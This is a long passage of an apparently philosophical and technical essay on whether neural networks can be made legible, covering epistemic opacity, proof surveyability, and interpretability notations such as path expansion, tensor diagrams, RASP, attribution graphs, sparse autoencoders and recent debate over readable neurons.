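Hutchins's description of a cockpit that remembers belongs to an approach called distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh argue that a process is cognitive because of how the parts of a system work together, not simply because it happens in a brain. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a similar claim about individuals. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook of useful facts. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was there before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

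The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can constantly and reliably affect a person's thinking without being part of it. On their view, thinking involves states that have meaning on their own, while marks in a notebook have only the meaning people give them. They add that human memory has typical patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list. So they see no good scientific reason to put human memory and notebooks in one category.

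Premise 1 holds whichever side is right. On Clark and Chalmers's view, a good notation can become part of a reader's mind and make the mind itself more capable, while on Adams and Aizawa's view, the mind stays inside the head and uses a better tool. Under both views, Otto gets to the museum and the auditor with the diagram gives the same answers.

"Understanding" should include what someone can do only while looking at notation. Otherwise hardly anyone would understand a long proof, since even the mathematician who wrote it usually needs to look at it again. The dispute would matter more if understanding had to work without notation, because Premise 1 would then require effects that remain after the notation is gone, as they do with the mental abacus.

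### Essential opacity

Philosophers of science have proposed a limit that seems to apply to whole teams and their instruments. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone if that person doesn't know, at a given time, all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the ones that bear on whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people, because no person or group can examine every step of such a fast and complex computation.

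Ordinary opacity can change, since its definition refers to a particular person at a particular time. Essential opacity can change too, because it depends on which elements are relevant, and notation can alter that. Suppose a computer adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one after another. No one would check a million additions by hand. But anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can work out that the result should be 500,000,500,000, and then has no reason to care about the individual additions.

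Humphreys's critics Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss imagined that mathematicians might one day find new functions that solve equations only a computer can handle today. Humphreys agreed that the opacity between the model and its application would then disappear. This makes his limit depend on the mathematics available at the time as well as on human nature. He could answer that the original computation would still be as opaque as before, but people would no longer need it.

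That answer matters for neural networks because people often want to know about the computation itself. With the symbol |x|, they can answer questions about the two-neuron network's output but not about its individual neurons. A new notation can therefore remove opacity for some questions but not others. Many simulations may also have no convenient formula.

Humphreys also quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that supports looking for better descriptions. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, it would produce a huge amount of data in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. Physicists can study both because they have concepts for them. So knowing each element of a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of knowledge they want.

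Other philosophers have modified the idea of essential opacity. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. That fits legibility well, since a reader can get better at answering some questions about a network without knowing everything in it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning doesn't come from people's limitations, in which case more training or more colleagues would not remove it. But a limit that comes from the process itself is evidence against premise 2, that networks have structure a compact notation can express, not premise 1.

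Adding colleagues can itself create opacity. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* attributes to Adam Smith the idea that dividing up work makes production opaque, because the contributions to even a simple product are spread across so many people. Similarly, if a hundred auditors each understand a hundredth of a network, none of them may know how it reaches a decision that involves all the parts. They would need a shared notation for passing on their results, and someone who could read the combined results.

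### Checking every step and grasping the whole

Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a related limit in notes that appeared after his death as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can take it in and reproduce it reliably. One of his comparisons is between numbers written as strokes and ordinary decimals. Even thirteen strokes are hard to take in until someone groups them:

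```
|||||||||||||
||||| ||||| |||
13
```

A child can add numbers in the thousands in decimals, but nobody can take in the same sum written in strokes. The decimal calculation is also what convinces us. If someone counted the strokes and got a different answer, we would normally conclude that they had miscounted. Wittgenstein therefore rejected the idea that the strokes are the real proof and the decimals only an abbreviation.

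This limit clearly moves with notation, but decimals only raise it without removing it, because no one can survey a multiplication of two numbers with a million digits each either.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko applied the idea to the four-colour theorem in 1979. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a computer, which went through well over a thousand cases in more than a thousand hours. Tymoczko accepted the theorem but argued that no mathematician could survey the proof. He thought people believed it partly because they trusted a machine, so their knowledge of the theorem was partly empirical, like knowledge from an experiment. Humphreys regrets that early philosophical discussions of computer-assisted mathematics got distracted by whether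 it involved a different sense of "proof".

A proof can be "surveyable" in the sense that each step can be checked, or in the sense that someone can grasp the whole. In 1997 four mathematicians published a simpler proof with 633 cases, which still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in a formal language, so that a general-purpose proof checker could confirm every step. His version is far easier to check than Appel and Haken's original, but no easier to grasp as a whole.

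A person can grasp the plan of the proof of the four colour theorem in a few minutes. If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and it would have to contain at least one of 633 arrangements of countries that mathematicians have listed. For every arrangement on the list, a computer shows that a map containing it can't be the smallest, so no map needs five colours. Someone who follows this knows in outline why the theorem is true, without having checked any of the cases.

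A neural network is in some ways the opposite of a proof that people find hard to check. Any computer can check each of its multiplications, but nobody has an outline of the whole. Here too, people could read a short account of a mechanism while computers check the details. This division works for the four-colour theorem because mathematicians have stated exactly what the computer must establish for each case. A label such as "this feature detects deception" is not exact enough for that. Before a computer can check such a claim, someone has to write it in a notation that specifies which activations and outputs would make it false.

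## Equations, diagrams, programs and graphs for model internals

Published accounts of what happens inside a model are rarely that exact. Rousell complains in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* that researchers explain circuits with an improvised mix of ordinary language, algebra, graphs and pictures. For example, when a sentence mentions John and Mary and then continues "John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 predicts "Mary". In the standard account, this prediction comes from "name mover" heads, which copy a name that other heads have not marked as a repeat. But the account doesn't explain how a head identifies a token as a name, or how it copies one.

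Researchers have proposed equations, diagrams, programming languages and graphs to improve on this. To judge a notation, we need to know which inferences it makes easier, for which readers, and what it hides.

### Multiplying out a small transformer

The algebra that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021 is easiest to follow in a model with no layers. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns a vector into 50,000 scores, one for each token that could come next. The whole model is the product W_U W_E, a table with a row and a column for each token. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

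Now add one layer of attention heads and no MLP. Each head h has an attention pattern A^h, a table of how much each position draws on each of the others, and a matrix W_OV^h that determines what the head copies. The symbol ⊗ pairs an operation on positions with an operation on vectors, so A ⊗ W means "mix the positions according to A and apply W to every vector". Id means "leave as it is". Since the heads add their results to the vector that is already there, the model is a product of three factors:

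T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Multiplying this out works as in school algebra, where u(1 + a + b)e = ue + uae + ube:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

In the first equation, each factor is a stage of the model. In the second, each term is a complete path from the input tokens to the prediction. One path skips the heads, and each head has its own path. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion".

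The attention patterns depend on the text. For each head, another 50,000 by 50,000 table, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, contains a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1.

Path expansion therefore describes each head with two tables. One gives the earlier tokens that the head draws on when it reaches the current token, and the other gives the next tokens that become more likely as a result. Together they contain patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind". A reader couldn't find these patterns in the original matrices, because their entries refer to vector coordinates whose meaning nobody knows. Elhage and colleagues used the tables to conclude that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied, meaning that they made an earlier token more likely to appear again.

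The tables also let a reader predict mistakes without running the model. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its first table links "keep" with "in" and "at", and its second links "keep" with "mind" and "bay". Neither table can record which ending belongs to which preposition, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. Being able to predict them makes the model more legible, at least to readers who are comfortable with linear algebra.

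But the rewritten model is far longer than the original. A one-layer model with 12 heads and the dimensions of GPT-2, where the vector at each position has 768 entries and each head works with 64, has about 79 million weights. Path expansion turns these into 25 tables, one for the direct path and two for each head. Each table has 50,000 × 50,000 entries, or 2.5 billion, so the total is 62.5 billion, almost 800 times the number of weights. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database. In their view, how it works is no longer mysterious, but it contains too much for anyone to keep in mind. In practice, they searched the tables for the largest entries.

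More layers make the problem worse. With 12 heads in each of two layers, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 paths, because a path can go through no head, one head or two. With twelve such layers, there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the paths through two heads contributed little, so a reader could ignore most of the terms. They learned this by switching those paths off and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became, because the formula doesn't show which paths matter.

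The algebra also leaves out MLPs, which contain two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness, and few people would now try to read a large model by path expansion alone. The algebra's most lasting contribution is the method of recording a model's attention patterns on a particular text and then holding them fixed. In a model without MLPs, everything else is then linear apart from a rescaling step, so the effects of its parts add up. Later diagrams and graphs rely on the same method.

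### Drawing the products

Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, redraws much of this algebra in a notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971 and physicists still use. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices: a vector has one index, a matrix has two, and so on. In a diagram, each tensor is a shape with one line, or leg, for every index. Joining two legs means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Here is a matrix times a vector:

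```
M = 1  2     v = 5       first entry:   1×5 + 2×6 = 17
    3  4         6       second entry:  3×5 + 4×6 = 39

i ── M ── j   and   j ── v   join to make   i ── M ── v
```

One leg remains loose, so the result is a vector. Joining that leg to another vector, u = (1, 1), gives u ── M ── v, which has no loose legs, so the result is a single number, 17 + 39 = 56. A reader can tell what kind of object a calculation produces by counting the loose legs.

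For a product this small, the diagram saves nothing. Taylor's better example has ten tensors and thirteen indices:

```
Σ A_ij B_jkl C_lmn D_nop E_pq V_ir W_rks X_smt Y_tou Z_uq

A ─j─ B ─l─ C ─n─ D ─p─ E
│     │     │     │     │
i     k     m     o     q
│     │     │     │     │
V ─r─ W ─s─ X ─t─ Y ─u─ Z
```

To know from the formula that the result is a single number, a reader has to check that each of the thirteen letters occurs twice. The diagram makes this easy to see because it has no loose legs. Larkin and Simon found the same reduction in search in their pulley problem. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) similarly recommends the notation because tensor equations can become long and complicated.

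A trained reader can also see from the diagram a good order for the calculation. Suppose every index has ten possible values. Multiplying the top row together first gives a tensor with five loose legs, or 100,000 numbers, and a ladder with twenty columns would need 10²⁰. Working from left to right never leaves more than three loose legs, or 1,000 numbers, however long the ladder is. The formula contains the same information, but hardly anyone would notice the better order from its letters.

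The notation doesn't fit neural networks perfectly. It comes from quantum physics, where all the operations are linear, so it has no symbol for nonlinear functions like ReLU. Taylor draws a bubble around part of the diagram to show that the reader must work out everything inside before applying the function. With several layers of bubbles, the reader can no longer choose the order of the calculations.

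Taylor's diagram of GPT-2 still makes some facts about transformers easy to see. One line, or leg, represents position in the text. With attention held fixed, the attention pattern is the only tensor attached to that leg, so only attention can move information from one token to another. Elhage and colleagues' formula expresses the same fact by putting A^h on the left of the ⊗, but following a line is easier than remembering what the two sides of that symbol mean.

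Such a diagram omits nearly everything the model has learned. It shows where the weight matrices go but not what they contain, so GPT-2's diagram is the same before training, when its weights are random, as it is afterwards.

### Diagram languages for designers

The diagram languages of 2025 and 2026 are mostly for people who design networks. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) adapts Penrose's notation so that each tensor operation corresponds exactly to one line of code in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. The paper is about models whose designers build human concepts into the architecture. Its main example is Steerling-8B, a language model whose essential operations take up one diagram and 33 lines of code.

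Near the end of this code, the model adds up the vectors for its active concepts, subtracts the sum from its main vector, and then adds it back. Barbiero describes these steps as removing the concept information and restoring it. Readers can see from the code that the subtraction and addition cancel out, so the concepts affect the prediction only if someone changes them in between. They could easily miss this in a prose description.

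The notation is much less informative about meaning. Barbiero draws two common ways of extracting concepts from a network. In one, an algorithm finds directions in the activations and people label them afterwards. In the other, people define the concepts in advance and train the network to match their labels. Both use the same tensor operation and differ only in the training and in what the concepts mean, so a reader can't tell from the diagram whether a concept was defined in advance or guessed afterwards.

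Barbiero acknowledges that masking, nonlinear functions and operations such as "keep only the largest values" need improvised symbols. The diagrams also grow with the model, so Barbiero recommends combining small diagrams with a less detailed kind of chart. Barbiero uses examples to argue for the notation but does not test whether people read the diagrams more accurately than equations.

Other diagram languages have similar aims, including Vincent Abbott's neural circuit diagrams, which Barbiero mentions. Abbott and Gioele Zardini used these diagrams to derive ways of computing attention with less memory. This may be the best evidence that diagrams of networks can support new inferences, but those inferences are about running a network efficiently, not about what it has learned.

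There is little evidence about how well people can read these notations. Kasperski (2026), in *A New Visual Notation For The Design Of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a set of icons for layers on two people, a doctoral student and a postdoctoral researcher. They had 15 minutes to draw a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Both rated the icons five out of five for being intuitive and said they would use the tool again. But Kasperski didn't compare the icons with another notation or ask the participants any questions with right answers. The tool also lets users connect one input directly to another, which makes no sense in a network, so readers can't assume that a drawing shows a valid network.

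### Writing a model's algorithm as a program

A program can state what a network does with its input as well as how its parts connect. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. `select` compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` copies values from the marked positions. This program continues a repeated pattern, like the pair of attention heads known as the induction circuit:

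```
before = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens);
match  = select(before, tokens, ==);
next   = aggregate(match, tokens);
```

Suppose the text is "red blue green red". The first line gives every position a note of the token before it:

```
indices    0      1      2      3
tokens     red    blue   green  red
before     –      red    blue   green
```

At position 3 the current token is "red". The second line selects positions where `before` is also "red", and only position 1 matches. The third line copies the token from there, so the program predicts "blue".

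A `select` and its `aggregate` together correspond to one attention head, and arithmetic within a single position, such as `indices - 1`, corresponds to an MLP. The second `select` uses the result of the first `aggregate`, so this program needs two successive attention layers. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. They needed a page of matrix products to explain why, but a programmer who has spent a few minutes with RASP can see it in three lines of code. RASP is probably the easiest of these notations to learn.

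RASP is easy to read partly because its programs are idealised. Its `select` operation either marks a pair of positions or doesn't, while a trained attention head gives many positions different amounts of attention. Rousell argues that the design of RASP and its compiler Tracr puts convenient programming ahead of representing what real models do.

Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers already know the algorithm in the resulting network, so they can test whether an analysis method finds it. Someone who has a trained model but no program needs the reverse, a decompiler, and trained weights may not look like anything Tracr would produce.

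A short program can miss much of what the induction circuit does. In a careful test cited by Rousell, on text with many repetitions, the usual two-head explanation accounted for only 35% of the improvement in prediction that came from the induction head. To account for more, the researchers had to let the first head attend to the previous three tokens and add two other heads. The three lines of RASP are a correct program for the task and a readable summary of the model, but a badly incomplete description of it.

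Rousell's own language, TLang, is closer to the weights. Its variables are features, each with a direction in the model's activations, and its two basic operations are a single attention head and a single neuron. Suppose one feature is 1 when the current token is a name and another is 1 when the previous token was a name. A neuron can detect that both are true by adding them and subtracting a threshold:

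```
ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0
ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0
ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1
```

If both inputs were 0.7 instead, the neuron would output 0.4, so its "and" is a matter of degree. In RASP a programmer would write `and`, which would not show this behaviour.

Writing the John and Mary circuit in TLang exposed a gap in the usual explanation. One head has to notice that the second "John" is a repeat, which it does by looking for tokens identical to the current one. But every token is identical to itself, so this head would find a repeat everywhere. Rousell's solution relies on a marker at the start of the text. The head divides its attention equally between the marker and all the matching tokens, including the current one. Each match contributes 3 and the marker contributes −3:

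```
no repeat:     (3 − 3) / 2     = 0
one repeat:    (3 + 3 − 3) / 3 = 1
```

GPT-2 may handle the problem differently, but a complete explanation has to account for it, and the explanation in words left it out. The strongest argument for precise notation is that trying to write something down exactly can show people that they don't yet understand it.

Rousell compiled both circuits into weights and confirmed that the resulting models complete such patterns correctly. This shows that the programs work, but not that a trained model works the same way. Rousell hopes that researchers will eventually be able to measure automatically how well a TLang program matches a trained model. Before that, TLang would need ways to describe computations that many approximate components share, as well as the noise left over from training. Reading TLang also takes more knowledge than reading RASP, because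 readers have to know how a transformer encodes positions and how a head turns scores into attention.

### How an attribution graph works

The graphs that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025 start from a trained model instead of a program. An attribution graph describes the steps a model took to produce one token of output for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, construct it as follows:

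1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of features instead of neurons. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The training favours accurate imitation with few features active at once.
2. They run the original model on a prompt and hold its attention patterns fixed. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real one, they add an error term to make up the difference.
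3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. They remove the parts of the graph that matter least, and group the remaining features by hand.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge is the activation of the earlier node times the weight between the two nodes. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, as in this example with made-up numbers:

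```
from the "Dallas" feature      4 × 0.5  =  2.0
from the "state" feature       3 × 0.4  =  1.2
from an error term                         0.3
total input to "Texas"                     3.5
```

The feature becomes active if the total is above its threshold. A reader can also see that without the "Dallas" feature, the total would be only 1.5. Each weight between two features is a sum over all the direct routes from one to the other, including those through attention heads. In this respect, the graphs extend path expansion to models with MLPs.

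The error terms guarantee that the graph gives exactly the model's output, so this match is no evidence that the substitute works like the model. The substitute's performance without error terms is a better indication. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, leaving out prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it. The substitute's most likely next token matched the original's for about half of the remaining prompts.

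Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the simplified graph looked roughly like this:

```
Dallas  ──→ Texas ─────────┐
                           ├──→ say Austin ──→ "Austin"
capital ──→ say a capital ─┘
```

The graph makes it easy to predict the effect of changing an intermediate step. Suppressing the "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" but not "say a capital", and it did. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Neither the weights nor the architecture diagram would have suggested that experiment. The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so even in this clear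 case the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

A graph can correctly predict the general effect of an intervention but not the exact output. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the sum and another works out the last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

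### The cost of reading one graph

The small drawing of Dallas and Austin took a lot of work to produce. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Removing the least important parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many for anyone to take in at once.

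A person then has to decide which nodes belong together. In one prompt, a model smaller than Haiku had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues drew the three features as one box, though the differences between them might matter in another prompt. The researchers tried several automatic grouping methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

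The simplified graph therefore partly reflects the choices of the person who drew it. Lindsey and colleagues reduced the risk of fitting the drawing to the results by settling on the labels and groups before measuring the effects of suppressing anything.

A person needed a few hours to understand the circuits, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. If every attempt took three hours, each prompt that someone understood would have taken twelve hours of work, though people may well give up sooner on the unsuccessful ones. These readers were also specialists using an interactive tool that, by their own account, takes time to master. For anyone else, only the simplified drawing is legible, and they have to trust whoever made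 it.

The graphs have two large gaps. No one can interpret the error terms, and they have no incoming edges, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. The original graphs also show what information attention moved between positions but not why the model moved it. In the acronym example, the word "National" seems to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mostly affected which positions the attention heads attended to, but their experiments couldn't settle this because they also held the attention patterns fixed. Such experiments can confirm edges in the graph but can't reveal missing ones that act through changes in attention patterns.

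Interference weights also make it difficult to get from one prompt to a general account of the model. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the weights between features independently of any prompt, and looked at the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game. Many of these connections had no obvious link to games. Because interference can link features that are never active together, the researchers ranked pairs higher if they were often active at the same time. This made the list much easier to interpret, but it also moved some connections with tiny weights to the top, so the new list depends heavily on which texts the researchers used to measure activity.

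### Attribution graphs since 2025

Other groups soon took up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, with a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later described replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. In mid-2025 Anthropic researchers also began to address the gap around attention by splitting the score that determines how strongly a head attends to a position into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions involved, much as the token tables of 2021 had done for pairs of tokens.

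The free library removes most of the programming from making a graph, but people still have to spend hours labelling and grouping features, and adding attention gives the reader more to look at. A notation can reduce that work only if the same groups of features recur across prompts, so that people can name them once and recognise them afterwards.

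## Whether networks have parts that a symbol could name

People can name a group once and recognise it later only if it means the same thing each time. If a 7 sometimes meant four, with nothing on the page to show when, nobody could learn to calculate with it. Premise 2, that networks have structure a compact notation can express faithfully, therefore depends on finding parts with stable meanings. Neurons are the obvious candidates because nobody has to extract them. In the early 2020s much of the field gave up on interpreting them individually, and in the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that this had been a mistake.

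### Three concepts in two dimensions

The main argument against neurons was superposition. Suppose a network has room for two numbers but has to keep track of three unrelated concepts, A, B and C. It can give each concept a direction, a third of a turn apart:

```
A = ( 1,    0   )
B = (−0.5,  0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

When several concepts are present, the network adds their directions together. To read one concept, the next layer multiplies that concept's direction by the activations entry by entry, sums the products and applies ReLU.

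| Concepts present | Activations | A reads | B reads | C reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone comes out perfectly, two that appear together come out at half strength, and all three together cancel out. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, two or more coincide in about 0.03% of them. A network that used one number for A and the other for B would miss C in 1% of inputs, so overlapping the concepts causes far fewer mistakes.

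But the two numbers are confusing when read separately. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things in this way. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating polysemanticity with superposition. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two concepts with the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) don't overlap, yet both neurons respond to both concepts.

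### How sparse autoencoders try to separate concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to recover directions like A, B and C from a large sample of activations, without a list of the concepts. It usually has many more features than the activation vector has entries. For each vector, it calculates how strongly each feature is present, then rebuilds the vector by adding the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. When B is present, for example, one feature at strength 1 rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87). People or AI systems then label each feature based on the texts that activate it.

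The penalty on total strength is based on a guess about what concepts are like, and it can give misleading results. Suppose A and B often occur together. The autoencoder can rebuild (0.5, 0.87) from A and B at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. It can also add a fourth feature that points at (0.5, 0.87) and use it at strength 1. This has a lower penalty, even though the network has only three concepts. The list of features therefore depends partly on how many the autoencoder has room for and how heavily training penalises their use, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give each feature a permanent symbol.

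Sparse autoencoders also lose information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that when a language model has to use the rebuilt vector at one layer, it usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that it is difficult to convert a drop in prediction quality into computation correctly, but found the basic point plausible. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can score well on the usual summary measures, so a good score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the network has learned.

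### Cats, cars and a V shape

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, proposes in an October 2026 essay that neurons are readable after all, which would make much of this machinery unnecessary. He presents this as an informal working hypothesis. He had earlier helped build the case against it. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing the car in this combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

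He has also reinterpreted the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, he argues that it responds to a V shape found in both. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, had considered whether such a neuron might detect something cats and cars share, such as "sleekness", in which case snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The explainer said that researchers had run experiments like this and found only cats and cars. That was good evidence against sleekness but not against a V shape, because sorting pictures by the objects in them separates cats from cars however many pictures are examined.

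The tools of the time made this harder to notice. One of them started from a meaningless image and adjusted it to make a neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting images tended to show dogs, which misled people about what the neuron detected. The dogs probably appeared because InceptionV1 learned from photographs in 1,000 categories, about 120 of them dog breeds.

Suppose a network has only two neurons for hatchbacks, vans and cats. Under superposition, it may mix cats with vans, because the two rarely appear together. Cammarata instead expects one neuron for both kinds of car and one for cats. A coarse neuron like this is much easier to name than an arbitrary mixture. He trained image networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser neurons of this sort, while in larger ones a car neuron split into neurons for specific cars.

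These networks had a newer architecture than InceptionV1, which had almost no readable neurons in its last layer. With the changes, but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. This is good evidence that image networks don't have to be tangled. It is weaker evidence about why InceptionV1 was tangled, although he also retrained InceptionV1 and reports that even its least readable neurons had only expanded to cover neighbouring concepts.

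### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Language models matter more for the argument, but Cammarata's evidence on them is preliminary. He and his colleagues audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and they counted each sign, or "pole", separately. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand 2–4%.

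Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. In the example with three concepts, the second number is positive for B and negative for C, so the neuron represents two unrelated concepts but each of its poles represents only one. That may still be fine for a notation, which can have two symbols per neuron, one for each pole.

The essay contrasts the 90% with the result of a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. In 2023, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, and for 5,203 of them the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations. The two studies used different models, tools, units and thresholds for interpretability, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not measure progress.

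Cammarata himself warns against relying on the 90% figure. It depends on how far the auditor looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of that era. Some of its activations seemed unrelated to ships because the tool showed the team only the preceding words. When the team looked at the text that followed, they found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

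Another neuron responded to "iy" early in training. It then grew to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that grows smaller branches. This history explains why the finished neuron activates on both "iy" and "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it an arbitrary mixture.

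In each of these cases, the network stayed the same, and the neuron became readable because people changed their categories or looked at more of the context. Part of the apparent illegibility therefore came from how people were reading the network. This supports the hope for new notations, because a symbol could stand for an unusual concept such as "V shape found on cats and cars" or "iy and what grew out of it".

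### When a label is too easy to find

Letting readers revise their categories is a problem because a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two things. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, mentions a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. This could be because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", or because Colorado has tornadoes. Both explanations sound good, so neither should count for much until it predicts something new.

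Tigges and colleagues therefore tested descriptions by prediction. AI agents experimented on neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote a description of each in plain language. A separate AI model then had to use the descriptions in three ways:

- It judged whether a neuron would respond somewhere in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- It guessed the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the real strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
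- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass, since even a description as vague as "sea travel" would distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from random text. The second is much harder to pass with a vague description, because it depends on how strong each activation is and on what the rest of the model does with it. But the second test covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found are the ones people can describe most precisely.

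Concentrating on strong activations is reasonable if the weak ones don't matter much. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

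Other researchers had reached a similar view of neurons before the essay appeared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons are as sparse as a sparse autoencoder's features, and built a method for tracing circuits made of neurons. An attribution graph made of neurons needs no error terms because it doesn't use a substitute model.

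### Why a named neuron may still explain little

The best-known critics don't deny that many neurons are readable. Nanda thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too broadly. According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda also called the work interesting but said it didn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford said the work doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who gave the 0.01% estimate of how much people understand, wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

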